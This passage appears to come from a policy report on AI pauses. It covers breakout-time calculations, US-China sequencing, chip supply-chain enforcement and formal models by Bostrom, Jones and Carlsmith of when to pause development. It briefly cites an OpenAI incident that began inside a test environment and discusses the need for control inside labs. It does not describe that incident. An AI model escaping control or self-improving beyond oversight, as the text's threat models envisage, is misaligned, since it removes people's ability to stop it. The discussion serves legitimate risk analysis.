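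A good model helps to build a better one, whereas uranium does not help to enrich more uranium, so the last stage of AI development takes less time than the stage before it. Someone who thinks that AI could improve itself without human help within one or two years would have to conclude that the best models are already too strong to keep, and that companies must delete models such as GPT-6. Even deleting them might delay this by only six to eight months, if models that anyone can download are about that far behind.

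The rest of the margin would have to come from limiting chips. Suppose a team with as many chips as a leading company would need 18 months to develop dangerous AI from the best downloadable model. If the speed of research rises with compute to the power of 0.45, as in Greenblatt's model, a team with half the chips would need about 25 months, and a team with a tenth would need about 51. The signatories could therefore allow stronger models if they allowed fewer chips in one place, or allow more chips if they limited models further.

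To calculate a breakout time, officials would have to know how good the best available models are, how many chips a cheat could secretly collect, and how fast AI-assisted research would go on those chips. They would also have to know how long inspectors take to notice a breach and how long governments take to act. The speed of research is the hardest of these to measure. METR estimated it at 1.9 for Anthropic, which cooperated, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If officials calculated a margin of 24 months from the central figure, the true margin could be anywhere from 16 to 30 months. A two-year margin leaves room for that error, but a six-month margin would not.

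If somebody published a technique that made training much cheaper, the body in charge might have to withdraw a model it had allowed. Companies would find it hard to build products on models that could be withdrawn. The Iran deal also shows that agreeing on a breakout time does not keep countries in a deal. The United States left in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance, and within a few years Iran's breakout time had fallen to weeks.

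### Slowing first or signing first

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, governments coordinate with each other before they have serious regulation at home. Lifland and colleagues at the project later suggested that it may be better to start with American rules and extend them to other countries. In 2025, Greenblatt had also labeled plans by letter, ranking them by the political support they need. His Plan A requires a strong international agreement. In his Plan B, the US government prioritizes lengthening the American lead, and developers use one to three years of that lead for safety. A pause that starts in the United States alone is closer to Greenblatt's Plan B, and would become his Plan A if China joined.

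| | Slow first, then negotiate | Sign first, then slow |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the slowdown | An American law or order | A treaty that binds both countries |
| Time gained | About a year, unless China joins | Years, perhaps decades |
| How to check compliance | Auditors inside American companies | Equipment that a hostile government cannot fool |
| How it could fail | China continues and closes the gap | Dangerous AI arrives before the signatures |

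Lifland and colleagues think China might follow an American slowdown without a treaty, because it also wants AI development to go safely. If China does not follow, the United States will at least have learned how to run a slowdown, and political conditions may change.

Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. He was not discussing a pause, but this is the reason many American officials would want China bound first. On this view, a slowdown gives up some of the country's protection. It may also give up bargaining power, because China has less reason to make concessions for something the United States is already doing.

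As in the game between two developers, if the United States slowed down first, China would have little reason to follow unless it expected the United States to notice that China was still racing and speed up again. A US slowdown is therefore much more likely to work if it has an end date and a public condition. For example, the United States could slow down for six months and extend the slowdown only if China accepts a matching limit. If the United States seemed unable to reverse its slowdown, China would have a reason to wait.

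The history of nuclear testing contains evidence for both camps. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, without a treaty. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing with a large series it had prepared during the pause. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere, and less than two months later the three governments signed a treaty banning them. Kennedy's offer was less risky partly because countries could detect each other's atmospheric tests from far away. Nobody can yet detect a training run as reliably, so an American president who made the same offer on AI would take a larger risk.

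### Checking each other, and the countries that make the chips

A slowdown in the United States alone needs the least verification. Lifland and colleagues think that auditors inside the companies, backed by the government, would be enough, since a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres. A state might do so, and it could also alter equipment before it is installed or hide chips at a military site. An agreement between states would therefore need stronger tools, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips, or data centres refitted so that they can run models but not train them. Until one of these is ready, an agreement might mean switching off most AI chips.

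Slowing first would still require some verification between the two countries. American officials would have to watch Chinese progress closely enough to know when to speed up again. If they hoped China would follow, Chinese officials would need a way to confirm that the American slowdown was real. The United States could invite Chinese technicians to a few data centres, or publish power and chip records that China could compare with its own intelligence. Either would reveal something about American technology, so American officials would have to decide how much secrecy to give up to show that they had slowed down.

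The longer an agreement lasted, the more unused chips would build up, and a government that left the agreement could use them all to race. Plan A therefore includes what Lifland and colleagues call "mutually assured compute destruction." This measure is less necessary for a shorter domestic slowdown.

Other countries could defeat an agreement between the United States and China, or make it much easier to enforce. Goldstein considers a pause infeasible without control of the chip supply chain, including physical checks. The Dutch company ASML makes only about 60 of its most advanced chipmaking machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and they depend on optics from the German company Zeiss. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If the Dutch, German, South Korean and Taiwanese governments joined the agreement, they could stop the supply of new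 chips without having to find hidden data centres. Goldstein reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022. At that rate, a one-year halt in production would leave the world with less than a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

That would not affect existing chips, so countries where Chinese or American companies rent data centres would also have to admit inspectors. The supply chain will become less useful for enforcement if China learns to make advanced chips by itself. Taiwan is the most awkward case. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan, moments after asking for cooperation on AI. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without signing, but this would depend on Beijing accepting it.

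## Calculating the best moment to pause

If the United States and China agreed to pause, they would still have to decide when and for how long. A delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but it also postpones whatever good AI would do, which might include preventing deaths. Several writers have tried to weigh the added safety against the delayed benefits with a formula.

### A crude rule for one more year

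About 0.7% of the world's people die each year. As a rough illustration, suppose that safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, that unsafe superintelligence would kill everyone, and that only people now alive count. If superintelligence is delayed by a year, about 0.7% of them die in the meantime. The delay still reduces expected deaths if the year of safety work cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

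If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth every year, the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points, which is enough to justify the delay. After ten years the risk is about 7%, and another year would remove only 0.7 points, which is no longer enough.

The answer depends on which harms of delay are counted. If AI would prevent only half of those deaths, a cut of 0.35 points a year is enough. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would ignore most individual deaths and consider the chance that humanity destroys itself in another way during the delay, such as through nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) puts that risk at about 0.1% a year. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but he writes here only for himself.

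| What a year's delay costs | Cut in risk that justifies it | Risk at which to stop waiting | Wait, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths among people now alive | 0.7 points | 7% | 10 years |
| Half of those deaths | 0.35 points | 3.5% | 17 years |
| A year of other risks to humanity's survival | 0.1 points | 1% | 28 years |

The long waits depend on safety work continuing to reduce the risk at the same rate. Suppose that after five years, with the risk at 12%, the rate of reduction slows from 10% a year to 1%. Each further year of waiting then lowers the risk by only about 0.12 percentage points. Someone who counts only the living would go ahead at once, while someone who counts future generations would wait about 17 more years, after which the risk would still be 10%.

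### An equation for the launch date

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), works out a fuller version in his 2026 paper on timing. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves the effect on future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases expected years of life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies. This is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

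Bostrom then lets the planner wait. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which safety work lowers it, so that the risk at a launch t years from now is p(t) = p₀e^(−rt). Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The expected years of life remaining are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by 1,400 years. The best launch date is

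t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or today, if that number is negative. This is the crude rule with two corrections. It credits AI with preventing deaths only if the launch succeeds, and it subtracts the few people who would die anyway.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
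| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best time to wait is longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace. If the work is fast, most of it is finished within a few years, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extreme.

A planner who starts at 20% and cuts the risk by a tenth each year waits only eight months here, and launches with the risk still near 19%. The crude rule gave ten years for the same case. Most of the difference comes from the death rate. Bostrom's 2.5% would be right if people had the same chance of dying each year at every age, but most people are fairly young and most deaths come late in life. At his rate, 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years, while the true figure is probably below 10%. Carlsmith, who uses 0.75%, thinks Bostrom's rate is too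 high by enough to matter, though he had not fully worked out why. He seems to be right for delays of a few years. With 0.75% in the equation, the planner waits more than eleven years.

Discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future, also lengthens the wait. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count as much as about 33 undiscounted years, so there is less to gain by launching early. The eight-month wait grows to 2.6 years. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best plan changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best plan in both cases is to launch now.

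### Why the best pause may come late

So far, safety work has progressed at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to progress fastest just after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. Amodei argues similarly that a pause in 2023 would have been wasted.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after AGI, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% from then on. If the risk is 5% when AGI arrives, the best pause before deployment lasts 0.3 years (3.6 months). If it is 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, and if it is 80%, 6.3 years. Each of these pauses ends exactly when he assumed that progress would slow. The calculation therefore supports pausing while safety research is going quickly, but it cannot show how long that will last.

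If the planner can also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan is often to build it sooner. If AGI would otherwise be five years away and the risk is 20%, the planner does best to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that a pause is most valuable once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it fully, and that it should usually last months or a few years. He adds that this does not by itself support any particular policy, because a real pause could go wrong in many ways.

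Bostrom also adds safety tests. Each time the risk has fallen by a fifth, the planner runs a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. In all eight of his scenarios, a planner who can respond to the results does better than one who fixes the length of the pause in advance. In one, the average wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2. This is a good argument for using evidence to decide when to end a pause instead of setting a date, although Bostrom notes that tests like these could not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

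The model's weakest assumption is that all the danger comes at launch, so an AGI waiting in a laboratory does no harm. But the July incident at OpenAI began inside a test environment, and a thief could copy a finished AGI at any point during the pause. Pausing late is safe only with good security and control inside the company, and hurrying to AGI leaves less time to build them.

Some readers objected more to the paper's ethics than to its mathematics. One commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent". That description fits the advice to hurry towards AGI, but it fits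 less well where the risk is high and safety work makes steady progress, since the best choice in the model is then to wait for years.

Interests differ even among people now alive. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait.

### Extinction risk against economic growth

The economist Charles Jones starts with income instead of lifespan. In the simplest model that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, presents, AI raises consumption by g = 10% for every year that people use it, and each of those years carries a probability δ of ending humanity. People should go on using it until

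v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, divided by what a person consumes in a year. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and people should keep using AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the value of consumption rises with its logarithm, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so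 they should stop at once in either case. Jones made up both values of δ to illustrate the trade-off.

In this model, the yearly risk from AI never falls, so once development stops, it never resumes. Houlden (2024) adds the option of a temporary pause in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. In 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing is best.

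Jones is otherwise cautious, but he finds that a large risk of extinction can become acceptable if AI also lets people live much longer. This holds even for people who gain little from higher incomes, because the gain and the loss are then both measured in years of life. The case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on medicine, and on whether the best medicine needs superintelligence. In the scenario with the 70% rate, Bostrom finds that if death rates dropped to those of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI existed, the best pause at a 50% risk would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. He doubts that weaker AI could save so many lives so soon, partly because clinical trials take time.

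### When restraint helps and when it does harm

Carlsmith first imagines a pause that covers everyone, starts and ends for good reasons, and has no side effects. He thinks a wise civilisation would in that case delay superintelligence by at least several years. To justify the delay, safety work would only have to reduce risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. He finds this rate easy to believe for the first few years but harder to believe for decades.

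For the same reason, he criticises campaigners who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. Humanity faces other dangers while it waits, so at some point a small remaining risk from AI is better than more delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had also suggested that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept. On this view, PauseAI's condition of "provably safe AI" is too strict.

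Restraint helps most when making the next systems safe takes longer than a race allows. A developer with a lead can slow down on its own, but only until its rivals catch up. Slowing down for longer requires rivals to hold back too, which Carlsmith thinks may be easier than people assume. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Racing therefore lowers the risk by 10 points if the rival races, but raises it by 40 points if the rival holds back. So a government can cause a race by assuming that its rival will race.

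Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about regulation within one country, because an agency can approve a company's next model without owning it, as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Regulation between rival states is much harder. To judge an American model, an international agency would have to see how it works, and staff loyal to Beijing could leak its methods. The governments could instead share their methods freely, merge their projects, or let one dominant power enforce the rules on the others. The last two options concentrate power, the harm that worries him most. He also fears that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states, and that a badly run pause would cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

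Better methods also limit how long a pause could last. Carlsmith uses about the same rate of improvement as Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, unless AI does much of the research. He concludes that an international pause could last a few years but probably not decades, and that the first few years are the most valuable for safety research anyway.

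### What happens when development resumes

A pause can also do harm when it ends, because of the overhang that Lifland warns of. If a company's computing power and the efficiency of its methods each triple during a one-year halt to large training runs, the first run afterwards can be nine times as effective as the last one before. AI is then about as capable as it would have been without the pause, so the danger comes no sooner and only slightly later, but everyone has missed the chance to study the models in between. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn most from the strongest systems, those models would have been the most useful to study.

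*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* dismisses this problem as small compared with the acceleration that will come once AI does research without people. That comparison may be right, but the stored chips could also run the AIs doing that research. A better answer is to limit chip production and research as well as training, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does.

Leicht is more worried about who would lead after a pause. He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have hoped. New methods have arrived only about as fast as the chips to run them, several private companies lead rather than a monopolist or a government, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He conceded that the reply made a fair point against treating a pause as a new draw, but argued that a pause would probably ruin the investment that sustains this arrangement. Companies and governments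 would still know that advanced AI was possible, and some would look for ways to build it that inspectors could not detect.

The crude rule can include this danger. If a one-year pause cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, but there is a 20% chance that a developer whose AI is 10 points more dangerous takes the lead as a result, the pause gains nothing, because the expected increase in risk is also 2 points. These figures are invented, and the real dispute is about how likely a pause is to cost the current leader its lead.

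Leicht thinks it would be high for any pause that could pass in the United States. The votes would have to come from people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies as well as extinction, and politicians facing an election would accept a domestic halt and leave the treaty for later. The reply expects American security officials to oppose a halt by one country and the president to veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht answers that this would require officials with enough power to delay a popular law for months or years, but too little power or interest to kill it. His argument is the stronger one. However, his own plan, which starts with transparency and outside assessment and then makes narrow fixes, does not explain what a government should do if the assessors conclude that only a halt would be enough.

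### Inputs that nobody can measure

The death rate is the only input to these calculations that statisticians measure well, and even on that Bostrom and Carlsmith differ by a factor of three. Nobody can measure today's risk of extinction from AI, or how much a year of safety research lowers it, so in his model of compute allocation Gan had to set the productivity of safety research by judgement. The size of the medical benefits, the chance of some other catastrophe and the chance that a worse developer takes over are also guesses.

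How long to wait depends heavily on these inputs. Two assessors might agree that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year but disagree on whether the risk is 20% or 50%. In Bostrom's first model, the assessor who put it at 20% would wait eight months, and the one who put it at 50% would wait more than nine years. No experiment could settle which of them was right, so a law that required a pause whenever the risk exceeded, say, 10% would leave the decision to whoever chose the assessors.

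The trigger for a pause has to depend on something people can observe. Bostrom's late pause does not yet have such a trigger, because it begins with AGI, which he declines to define precisely. Anthropic's threshold, a model that could replace its research staff at no more than five times their cost, comes closer, because testers could at least try the model on the researchers' work.

Under the marginal rule, the decision to end a pause would depend on whether more waiting is still useful. Every three months, reviewers could report how many serious faults researchers had found and fixed, and whether the fixes also worked on models they weren't designed for. The pause would continue while this work was going well. If progress had nearly stopped, there would be less reason to wait, even if considerable danger remained. Many people will find that hard to accept, and a lack of new discoveries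 could also mean that the remaining faults are better hidden.

The drafter must also decide what happens if the reviewers disagree. Bostrom compares a government that keeps postponing a launch to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps waiting a little longer. To prevent repeated delays, a pause could lapse unless governments voted to renew it. But if the risk is really 50% and falling, letting the pause lapse would be a much worse mistake than waiting another year.
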